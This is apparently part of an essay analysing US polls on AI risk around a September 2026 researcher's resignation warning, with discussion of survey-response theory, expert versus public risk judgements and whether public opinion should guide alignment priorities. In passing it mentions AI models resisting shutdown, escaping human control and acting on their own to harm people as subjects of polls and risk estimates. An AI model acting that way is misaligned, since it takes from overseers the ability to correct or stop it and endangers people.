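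After reading a text about deception with faked videos, 38% of people wanted an immediate pause in the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 3 and 15 points. The text increased support for a measure that people usually associate with fears of catastrophe.

### From concrete harms to wider rules

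That result bears on the last step of the argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with harms that people recognise, then use the public pressure to win rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. After a death linked to a chatbot, for instance, legislators might require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and accept legal liability. A regulator could then use the same powers against a model that might escape human control. The paper compares this strategy to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental cause.

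The experiments partly support this. Reading about deception or job loss made people want more government action, and in Jungherr and colleagues' study they wanted action on far more than elections. But people who wanted action on jobs were no more willing to sign a petition, and the effect had disappeared within about two months. None of these experiments tested whether public demand leads to laws.

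Another premise of the argument is that AI ranks low among public concerns, which may be becoming less true. In a 15-country poll of more than 18,000 people, reported by GZERO Media (2026) in June, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. Concern about extinction in particular has risen since the paper appeared.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign about concrete harms might stall after an easy victory. A law that kept children off companion chatbots would satisfy many worried parents without requiring anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

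## When warnings dominate the news: September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a warning that AI companies were risking everyone's lives became national news in the United States within hours. If agenda-setting works for AI as it does for other issues, Americans should then have begun to see AI as a more important problem. Polls published that month found widespread fear of extinction, but pollsters had rarely asked the same questions earlier in the year. On one question that a pollster did repeat, opinion of AI was no worse than in March.

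### From a resignation to national news

That evening Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger also personally estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

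Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Coxon's post had 104 million views by the next day and that *The Wall Street Journal* covered it within hours. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) lists CBS, the BBC, the *Guardian* and Axios among the outlets that reported Hubinger's estimate. Neither writer counted the coverage systematically, but the warnings clearly reached a very large audience. They also came in a persuasive form, since an insider's claim in the experiment with UFO videos convinced people only when a supporter spoke next, and Coxon had a supporter who still worked for the company.

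The most direct test of agenda-setting would be to repeat a question about salience, and a good baseline would be the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues in May and June. In a conversation about that poll published by The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis to make AI more salient to the public. But most of the questions that made headlines in September were about how worried people were or how serious they thought the risks were, rather than about salience.

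### Opinion before the warnings

The best baseline is a panel survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of interviews with US adults, the first from 17 February to 20 March and the second from 16 June to 19 July, and 1,241 people took part in both.

The share who expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative was 41.9% in the first wave and 39.5% in the second. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it runs from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3. This interval is narrower because comparing the same people avoids the need to allow for differences between two samples.

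Opposition to building data centres nearby rose much more, from 48.9% to 60.6% in four months. It went up by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats. Views on one consequence of AI therefore shifted while people's overall expectations barely changed. If the center had asked about data centres only in March and October, readers could easily have credited the September warnings with a change that had already happened.

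The panel is an incomplete baseline for September. The center did not ask about extinction, and it asked about each area of life in only one wave, so those answers can't show a trend until someone repeats the questions. In June and July, 69% expected AI to harm privacy and data security, 61% children's safety online, 58% employment and 51% the accuracy of online news.

YouGov has asked about extinction for longer. It asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth.

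| Interviews | Pollster | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 3 April 2023 | YouGov | 19% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | YouGov | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | YouGov | Not given | 36% |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | YouGov | 18% | 45% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, a summary on a marketing website. Including it makes the series look less steady, with concern falling by 7 points in a year and then rising by 9 over the next 16 months. With samples of about 1,100 people, chance rarely produces a difference of more than about 5 points, even after allowing for weighting, so at least some of that movement is probably real.

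By April 2026, concern was back to about its April 2023 level. In between, researchers and company heads had signed the statement on extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out, and *The AI Doc* had opened in cinemas four days before the last interviews began. None of this seems to have produced a lasting national rise above the April 2023 level. That level was already high by some standards, and that month's poll came just after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development.

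### The September polls in order

News reports usually give the date a poll was published, but the date people answered it matters more here. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) came out on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned. A poll published that soon could include people who answered before the resignation or before they had heard about it.

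On the same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll. These may be three accounts of one poll. If so, some of the Americans whom one headline called "terrified" had told the pollster only that the risk was moderate.

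CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* followed on 18 September. Most Americans in its poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. YouGov interviewed people between 18 and 21 September for *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. The last poll that month was the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

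| Interviews in 2026 | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February–20 March | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41.9% expect AI's impact on the US to be negative |
| Published 30 March | Quinnipiac University | 55% expect more harm than good in daily life |
| 31 March–2 April | YouGov | 45% are concerned about AI ending the human race |
| 29 May–3 June | The Argument | 6% put AI among their top two issues |
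| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 39.5% expect AI's impact on the US to be negative |
| 8 September | | Coxon resigns |
| Published 16 September | Reported by Common Dreams | 63% fear that AI could end humanity |
| Published 18 September | CBS News | Most worry that AI will act on its own to harm people |
| 18–21 September | YouGov | 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious |
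| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% are concerned about human survival; 53% expect more harm than good in daily life |

The figures in the last column (45% in April, 63% in mid-September and 73% at the end of September) are answers to three different questions, so they don't by themselves show a steep climb.

### Comparing like with like

The Quinnipiac pollsters asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, and 34% expected more good both times. The big change came before March, when the share expecting more harm rose 11 points from its April 2025 level, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

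If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, sampling error could hide a rise of two or three points between March and September, but is unlikely to hide one of ten. The lack of a large rise is a little surprising, because people in experiments thought worse of AI in general after a single alarming article. Perhaps most Americans paid less attention to the news than participants pay to a text they have to read. The poll question may also be too narrow, since someone who now fears extinction more could still expect AI to be useful in daily life.

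The 73% figure has no such match. It combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In April, YouGov asked whether AI *will* cause the end of the human race. It is easier to worry about something that could potentially happen, and a threat to survival may fall short of extinction.

The two polls also treated undecided people differently. In YouGov's, 18% were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who did give an answer, the shares were

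YouGov, April: 45 / (18 + 27 + 22 + 16) ≈ 54%

Quinnipiac, September: 73 / (73 + 25) ≈ 74%

Leaving out the undecided reduces the gap from 28 points to 20. The remaining 20 points might come from the wording, the different samples, the September warnings or a combination of these, and the figures can't show how much each contributed.

Questions about likelihood are no easier to compare. SmarterArticles cites an October 2025 Yahoo News survey, conducted by YouGov, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In The Argument's poll in spring 2026, 27% called extinction likely. These two polls differ by 26 points even though both came before the warnings, so it makes little sense to subtract either figure from the 63% of mid-September and treat the difference as an effect of the news.

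Even small changes in the answer options can create a false trend. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in May, and 63% in late July. The May answers add up to 100% with no undecided people, whereas 11% in July chose none of the three speeds. Among those who did choose one in July, 63 out of every 89 said too fast, which is again 71%. A pollster who used the July figure as a baseline and left out the "not sure" option in September would have found an 8-point rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

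### Whether jobs, misuse and extinction rose together

A few questions about particular threats do match across polls. Only the last row of the table spans 8 September.

| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| AI will reduce US jobs over ten years | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
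| AI will reduce jobs in my industry (workers only) | YouGov | 31% (June 2025) | 41% (April 2026) | +10 |
| Very concerned about deepfakes | YouGov | 63% (June 2025) | 63% (April 2026) | 0 |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race | YouGov | 43% (June 2025) | 45% (April 2026) | +2 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |

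Before the warnings, three pollsters found that more people expected AI to cut jobs, while worry about deepfakes was unchanged and worry about extinction rose by an amount that chance could easily explain. In Gallup's figures, which were online by 7 September, the expectation of job losses rose most among people near the start or end of their careers. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

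However, the questions about jobs measure perceived likelihood, while those about deepfakes and extinction measure concern. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their own job or having their hours or pay cut hardly changed either, from 35% to 36%, even as more of them expected their industry to shrink. Concern about deepfakes also had less room to rise, because about four in five people were already at least somewhat concerned.

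The closest thing to a comparison between threats in September is a forced-choice question in the Quinnipiac poll. 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Deliberate misuse still came first after weeks of news about AI that might escape control. But the share choosing autonomous agents could have been 20% or 40% in August, so the result doesn't show whether the warnings changed the order. Because respondents had to choose one threat, it also can't show whether worry about one displaced worry about the other.

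### What else was changing

Even a perfectly matched rise between July and September would have had causes other than Coxon and Hubinger. AI companies were releasing new models, and users could see for themselves that AI was getting better. The argument over data centres was growing. Politicians were campaigning for the November midterms, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

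Some of these events are part of the warnings' effect. If a senator speaks about AI because of Coxon's resignation, and the speech worries voters, the resignation indirectly caused that worry. This isn't true if the senator would have given the speech anyway. Poll trends alone can't separate the two cases, though interviews with campaign staff or a record of earlier speeches might help.

An interrupted time series is the usual way to estimate the effect of a sudden event without an experiment. Researchers use many readings from before the event to predict what would have happened without it, then compare the prediction with what did happen. A simple version is

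concern at time *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × after × (*t* − *T*)

*T* is the date of the event, and "after" equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. *b* is the earlier trend, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. A positive *c* and a negative *d* would mean that concern jumped and then declined relative to the earlier trend.

YouGov's question on extinction shows why so many readings are necessary. Concern rose by 9 points in the 16 months to April 2026, and at that rate it would have reached about 48% by mid-September. But it rose by only 2 points in the nine months between the last two readings, a rate that would have brought it to about 46%. If YouGov had then found 50%, the estimated effect of the warnings would be 2 points using the first trend, 4 using the second and 5 if researchers ignored the trend altogether.

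More frequent polls also reduce sampling error. With 1,000 people in each poll, one poll before the event and one after have an 80% chance of detecting a jump of about 6 points. Twelve weekly polls before and four after would have the same chance of detecting a jump of about 2.5 points, if there were no trend to estimate as well. Few pollsters ask about AI that often. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI are rare, and that two of the few recurring series, both by YouGov, come out only twice a year. Both could miss a jump in concern that came in September and faded by December.

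Researchers would ideally compare the United States with a country where people had not heard the warnings. Britain would be a poor choice, because its media covered them too, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported on public concern there in the same week. It might work better to compare concern about AI with concern about another risk, such as nuclear weapons, in the same polls. If both rose by the same amount, people had probably become more anxious in general.

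Self-selection would skew a comparison of people who heard the warnings with people who didn't. In late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. In 2023, YouGov found this concern among 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37% of those who never did. People who knew a lot about AI or used it often were presumably also more likely to notice the September news.

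A cheaper design could use the Annenberg panel. In each wave, the center questions one part of its sample first and the other a week or more later. If it assigns people to the two parts at random and a major warning falls between them, the difference between the two groups' answers estimates the combined effect of the warning and anything else that happened in those weeks. In 2026, neither gap included 8 September. The center could still question the same 1,241 people again, and 93% of its spring respondents had returned for the summer wave.

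### Whether the worry lasted

The September polls took place at most about three weeks after Coxon's post. That is too early to call any change in opinion adoption, because the effects of the politicians' statements about AI and jobs had disappeared after about two months. Repeating the CBS and Quinnipiac questions word for word in November or later would be a better test, but no pollster seems to have published such a poll.

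YouGov did ask a broader question on 5 November, *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). When it asked the same question in the spring, 46% of Americans expected negative effects and 31% expected positive ones. But a question this general can't show whether fear of extinction has faded.

Behaviour is also a doubtful guide to whether people took the warning seriously. SmarterArticles points out that people read Hubinger's estimate and then went back to asking chatbots for help, and that 85% of chatbot users in the October 2025 survey found them at least somewhat helpful. But someone can consistently believe that today's chatbot is useful and that a future system might be deadly. Continued use does suggest that worry alone won't make many people boycott the industry.

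### Liberals and conservatives

The political gap has also widened, which national averages don't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

If liberals are about three-tenths of the adult population, a 19-point rise among them lifts the national figure by nearly 6 points even if nobody else changes. A pollster who published only the total might conclude that fear of extinction had risen slightly across the country. But people can also move in or out of the two groups. Someone who called themselves a moderate in 2023 and a liberal in 2026 can change the average for liberals without becoming any more worried.

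Two readings three years apart can't show when the gap opened. In YouGov's poll of late March and early April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race, and independents were the least concerned at 38%. The 4-point gap between the parties might mean much of the divergence came later. But Democrats and liberals are not the same group, and with only a few hundred respondents from each party, the true gap could easily have been zero or more than 10 points. A few weeks earlier, YouGov asked about technology in general and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that it would end humanity.

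Other surveys suggest that the parties had begun to diverge well before September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, the third in a series that began in October 2024. Between the first survey and the third, Democrats and Republicans swapped places in their confidence in AI. The September warnings may have widened a gap that already existed.

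How partisan opinion on AI looks also depends on the question. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The spring edition of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats chose "better" and 68% of Republicans chose "worse". But 24% of all respondents thought the two would have done about the same, more than on any of the other seven issues. Republicans and Democrats both became more hostile to data centres between spring and summer.

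When YouGov asked a general question about AI's risks in September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks were "very serious." Without earlier results for that question, it is unclear whether the partisan gap is an old disagreement, a response to the warnings or a result of the election campaign.

### What different audiences read

Liberals and conservatives may also have seen different news. Researchers can check this with content analysis, recording the threat, the party blamed and the proposed remedy in each story from September 2026, then comparing the counts across outlets by politics and by country.

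Headlines from that week show the kind of difference to look for, although four examples can't establish a pattern. Landymore's, in the technology magazine Futurism, described Americans as "terrified". The progressive site Common Dreams put the 63% next to complaints of industry "corruption", which presents the companies as part of the threat. CBS News led with the public's wish to slow AI down, and its summary mentioned scientific advances and jobs. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote only that Americans "see risk", in a story from the Turkish news agency Anadolu. When newspapers in different countries rely on the same agencies, their coverage of a big American story may differ less than their own reporting does.

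A full count would help explain why concern among conservatives stayed near 45%. If right-leaning outlets barely covered warnings about extinction, conservatives may have heard less about them, and more coverage might still change their minds. If those outlets covered the warnings as much as other outlets did, conservatives heard the same case and were not persuaded, perhaps because the outlets added a rebuttal or because of who else was giving the warnings.

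## Whether opinion shaped by media can guide alignment priorities

If people's worries about AI depend on the news they read, a developer that asks the public which AI failures to prevent first may end up following newspaper editors. A sceptic could put the argument like this:

1. Alignment priorities should answer to the public.
2. Developers and governments learn the public's priorities from surveys.
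3. Survey answers move with recent coverage.
4. Editors decide what gets covered.
5. Public input would therefore pass editors' choices on to the people who build AI.

The strength of the conclusion depends on how much news coverage affects people's answers. If coverage explains only a small part of those answers, developers would still mostly learn what the public wants.

AI developers have good reason to answer to the public. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable to nearly all of 24 risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. People who bear a risk that others create have a strong claim to a say in it. A developer could respect that claim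 by justifying its decisions publicly and obeying rules made by elected representatives, without having to reorder its research after every poll.

People show what they want when they vote, sue, complain, cancel subscriptions and answer surveys. Few vote mainly on AI, so surveys provide most of the detail about which AI harms matter to them. How well public opinion can guide alignment priorities therefore depends largely on what survey answers mean.

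### Answers without settled opinions

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, describes surveys that asked the same Americans the same policy questions at two-year intervals. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

People might have been changing their minds, but Converse found evidence against this. Answers from the first interview predicted answers four years later as well as answers from the second interview did. If opinions had been gradually changing, the more recent answer should have been the better guide. Converse proposed that some people had fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random. If *p* is the share with fixed opinions, half of the others repeat their answer by luck:

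*p* + (1 − *p*) / 2 = 0.65, so *p* = 0.30

By this calculation, only 30% of people had a real opinion on a typical question. A quarter of the rest, or 17.5% of the public, would have taken the same side three times in a row by luck. More than a third of the people who looked consistent would therefore have had no real opinion.

This model almost perfectly fitted one question, which asked whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought a small group had really changed their minds on those. Answers were also more stable on subjects close to people's lives, such as government job guarantees, than on foreign aid. A poll about AI and jobs may similarly capture more settled opinions than a poll about loss of control.

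Critics replied that people who give unstable answers may still have opinions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) rejects the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on public policy, partly because a person's answers can vary without being random.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), Zaller and Feldman suggested that survey answers vary because most people have reasons for favouring both sides of an issue, and answer by averaging whichever reasons come to mind at that moment. Reasons they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind, so a person may sincerely give conflicting answers at different times. One teacher told interviewers that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

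Suppose someone has six reasons to rank job loss as the top AI threat and four to rank loss of control first, and answers according to whichever reason comes to mind. They will name job loss 60% of the time, but will give the same answer in two interviews only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If thousands of such people are polled repeatedly, about 60% will name job loss in each poll, because the random changes cancel out.

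News coverage reminds many people of the same things at once, so its effect doesn't cancel out. If a week of stories makes each reason about loss of control twice as likely to come to mind, the share of people naming job loss falls to 6 / (6 + 8), or 43%. Loss of control becomes the public's top priority, although nobody has gained or lost a reason.

Asking people to think harder about an issue may not make their opinions more stable. Zaller and Feldman had some respondents discuss an issue before answering, but contrary to their expectation, this did not make answers more consistent from one month to the next. Less informed people became less consistent, though this may be partly because fewer of them declined to answer than in the comparison group.

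### How much editors decide

Editors make different choices about which AI risks to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. In US outlets rated as right-wing, 43% of articles on AI harms covered malicious use and 26% covered social, economic or environmental harm. In left-wing outlets, the shares were 36% and 37%. Outlets that covered the same category often focused on different harms within it. Some right-wing outlets worried that governments would misuse AI to promote left-wing ideas, while some left-wing outlets worried that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

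Yet people can also worry about risks that get little coverage. Allaham and colleagues found that the least covered category, overreliance on AI and loss of human agency, appeared in no more than 11% of articles in any country. A year later, dependence on AI for thinking ranked second among the harms that worried Americans in Anthropic's survey. People may have noticed this risk in their own lives, but coverage may also have changed in the meantime, and the researchers could analyse only articles that were free to read online.

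The effects of coverage are often small or short-lived. The effect of politicians' statements about AI and jobs was no longer detectable after two months, and concern about AI ending the human race was about the same in April 2026 as in April 2023. Rankings of issues seem to follow the news more closely. The case against letting media-shaped opinion guide alignment priorities is therefore strongest when a developer commissions a single ranking just after a scandal, and weaker when it asks several kinds of question over a few years.

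Twenty years after his paper with Feldman, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still thought that political leaders strongly influence what people say in surveys, but he now believed that his earlier work had neglected opinions that leaders can't easily shape. He also cited research showing that voters adopt their party's positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. Politicians often try to anticipate what the public will want, so the public also influences them. President Kennedy, for example, believed that voters would remove him from office if South Vietnam fell to communism, although polls didn't show such a strong commitment. If editors likewise choose stories they expect readers to care about, some of the priorities they pass on originally came from the public.

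### Learning, ignorance and the news that experts read

A person's answer may also change because they have learned something. Ruth, the hypothetical bookkeeper, gave her first estimate before she saw the documentary, but she had never heard of the danger then, so it was hardly a considered judgement. A sceptic who prefers the first estimate to her later, higher one needs some reason to think the film misled her.

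People who have learned something from coverage should be able to say what it was, still give their new answer after the coverage fades, and change less when they hear the same argument again. The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares fits this last pattern, since newcomers raised their estimates most. Politicians' statements about jobs had a short-lived effect, so they seem to have reminded people of the issue more than taught them about it. None of these signs shows that what people learned is true, since someone could remember a misleading account of an AI experiment for years.

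People who have never heard of a danger can stay unconcerned about it for years, so a stable opinion isn't proof of good judgement. The steady level of concern about extinction might mean that people had made up their minds by 2023, or that many paid little attention while AI systems became far more capable. If developers listened only to stable opinions, they would give the least weight to people who were still learning.

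Consulting experts instead of the public wouldn't remove the influence of the news. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew well, and overreliance on AI ranked 20th. It ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have been unusually salient to them, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. News coverage could be one reason those risks were salient, since experts may depend on journalists for subjects outside their field much as other people do, but the study didn't test this.

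### An experiment on AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether reading about AI safety changes experts' opinions. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Each then read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated the statements again.

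Three of the passages were warnings. The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained why AI systems might be hard to align, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The control passage, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, didn't mention extinction.

Concern rose slightly, but the changes were not statistically significant, and the warnings had about the same effect as the control article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field took the small changes as a sign that experts have coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

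The experiment was too small to show that experts are harder to influence than the public. Only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per passage. With groups that size, comparing the final answers for two passages would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations (4 / √22), or roughly one point on the five-point scale. The paragraph about AI's electricity use changed the public's belief by only about half a standard deviation. Comparing each expert's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss the smaller effects found among the public.

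The experts also disagreed widely before they read anything. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% thought that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Learning about the subject may have made people more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to study it.

Experts' opinions also varied with their jobs. When asked how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, industry professionals averaged 3.6 out of 5, while the few AI safety researchers surveyed averaged 1.6. A company can therefore influence the advice it gets by choosing which experts to ask, as an editor can influence a story by choosing whom to quote.

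### Value judgements and factual estimates

Even if experts and the public were equally easy to influence, they would not be equally qualified to answer every question. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the Space Shuttle, while engineers there put the actual risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The engineers were best placed to estimate the danger, but deciding how much danger was acceptable also required judging what a launch was worth, which takes more than engineering skill.

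Experts also can't decide by calculation alone which mistakes are worse. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a real heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Someone who wants AI companies to prove that a system is safe before release is also judging which mistake would be worse.

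In the simplest case, a precaution is worth taking if

*r* × *L* > *C*

where *r* is how much it reduces the probability of a harm, *L* is how bad the harm would be, and *C* is what the precaution costs. The value of *r* is a factual estimate, and the public is poorly placed to make it, since its estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question. *L* and *C* involve facts too, but they also depend on how people compare deaths with lost livelihoods or freedoms, and on what they are willing to give up.

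| Question | Mainly a matter of | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a model to resist shutdown? | Fact | Researchers who test models, and forecasters |
| Which tasks in an office could a model take over? | Fact | Researchers, and the people who do the work |
| Is mass unemployment worse than a small risk of catastrophe? | Value | The public |
| How much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical progress? | Value | The public, through its representatives |
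| Who may decide to release a dangerous model? | Value | The public, through its representatives |

Experts' estimates can also contain value judgements about how bad different harms are, and AI experts have no special authority on that question. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused the global collapse of democracy. They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

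Experts are not always reliable on probabilities either. Saeri and colleagues note that experts often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than forecasters with good track records do. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about its risks. A laboratory should therefore check its staff's estimates against those of outside forecasters.

### Where experts and the public differ

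In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs. Each person rated 15 of them. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to +100.

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
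| How likely it is within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk to oneself | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Usefulness | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Whether it would be positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The public was more negative overall, and risk counted for nearly twice as much in its judgements as in the experts'. This might suggest that the two groups have different values. But the formula that the researchers fitted to the experts' answers allows a check. With ratings expressed on a scale from −1 to +1, it is

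overall value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × usefulness

Using the public's average ratings for risk and usefulness gives

−0.101 − 0.195 × 0.347 + 0.623 × (−0.052) ≈ −0.201

Weighing the public's ratings of risk and usefulness the way experts do gives an average overall view of −20.1 on the original scale, almost exactly the public's actual average of −19.7. On average, the groups seem to differ mainly because the public sees more risk and less usefulness in these developments.

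Experts and the public could agree on every fact about what AI will do and still give different ratings, so the difference doesn't show that the experts are right and the public is wrong. The survey asked about risk to the respondent personally, and a translator may have more to lose from AI than a professor of computer science. The word "useful" also doesn't specify who benefits.

Likelihood is closer to a purely factual question, and the public and the experts largely agreed about which developments were more likely than others (a correlation of 0.73). But the public rated AI destroying humanity or escaping human control as more likely than the experts did, so experts do not always have to create public concern about these threats. The AI risk specialists whom Saeri and colleagues consulted seem much more alarmed than the academics whom Brauner and colleagues surveyed, though the two surveys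 asked different questions.

### When the public ranks jobs first and a laboratory ranks control first

Suppose several surveys over a year find that people want AI companies to put preventing job loss first, while a laboratory puts preventing loss of control first. The public and the laboratory both accept a 50% chance of severe job losses and a 2% chance of loss of control. If the same effort would reduce either risk by the same proportion, loss of control should come first only if it would be more than 25 times as bad (0.50 / 0.02). If the chance of loss of control is 0.2%, it would have to be more than 250 times as bad. The laboratory may have good evidence for the 2%, but it has no special authority to decide how much worse one outcome is than the other.

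The public could reasonably ask the laboratory to publish its estimates, explain the evidence for them and let independent researchers check them. People could also ask for a say in what it builds, such as whether it designs a product to help office workers or replace them. If the laboratory believes its work carries a 2% chance of disaster, people outside it can fairly ask who agreed to that risk on their behalf.

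The laboratory could ask people not to treat their ranking as an estimate of probability. If tests show that a model resists shutdown, that evidence is just as strong even if few people rank loss of control first. The laboratory could also point out that governments are better able to provide retraining and unemployment benefits, while its own researchers know more about controlling its models. It could ask people what they would give up for greater safety, such as earlier access to new products.

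Priorities should also depend on how effective the available remedies are. Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was, but not which remedies would work. A smaller risk that is easy to prevent may deserve attention before a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

The laboratory shouldn't treat a low ranking for loss of control as permission to accept the risk, because people may be very worried about a threat they don't rank first. It also can't assume that experts would dismiss the public's choice. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for AI misalignment, even if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which may have raised the figure for unemployment. Someone who cares mainly about deaths could still rank misalignment first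 based on the same estimates.

If a week of stories about AI companions moved them to the top of the public's list of AI risks, an AI laboratory would have little reason to reassign its researchers immediately. It should check whether its own chatbots were harming users, since the stories might contain new evidence. It should reconsider its longer-term plans if the new ranking lasted for months and appeared in answers to differently worded questions.

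The laboratory and the public might still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, even with better published estimates. The laboratory also has a commercial interest in how much risk is allowed. A legislature could set a limit that binds the laboratory and its competitors, so that more careful companies don't lose business to less careful ones.

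## Asking the public after it has heard several sides

A developer who wants public input that depends less on recent news can ask people after they have studied and debated a subject. If survey answers depend on which reasons come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman proposed, a briefing that covers several sides should help, because everyone will have been reminded of the same reasons just before answering. Whoever writes the briefing also gains some of the influence that editors have over ordinary polls.

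### How the methods work

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how chatbots influence their users' views, describes the procedure:

1. Organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of policy proposals.
2. They give participants background material that others have vetted for balance.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups.
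4. Experts who disagree with each other answer the participants' questions.
5. Organisers repeat the original poll.

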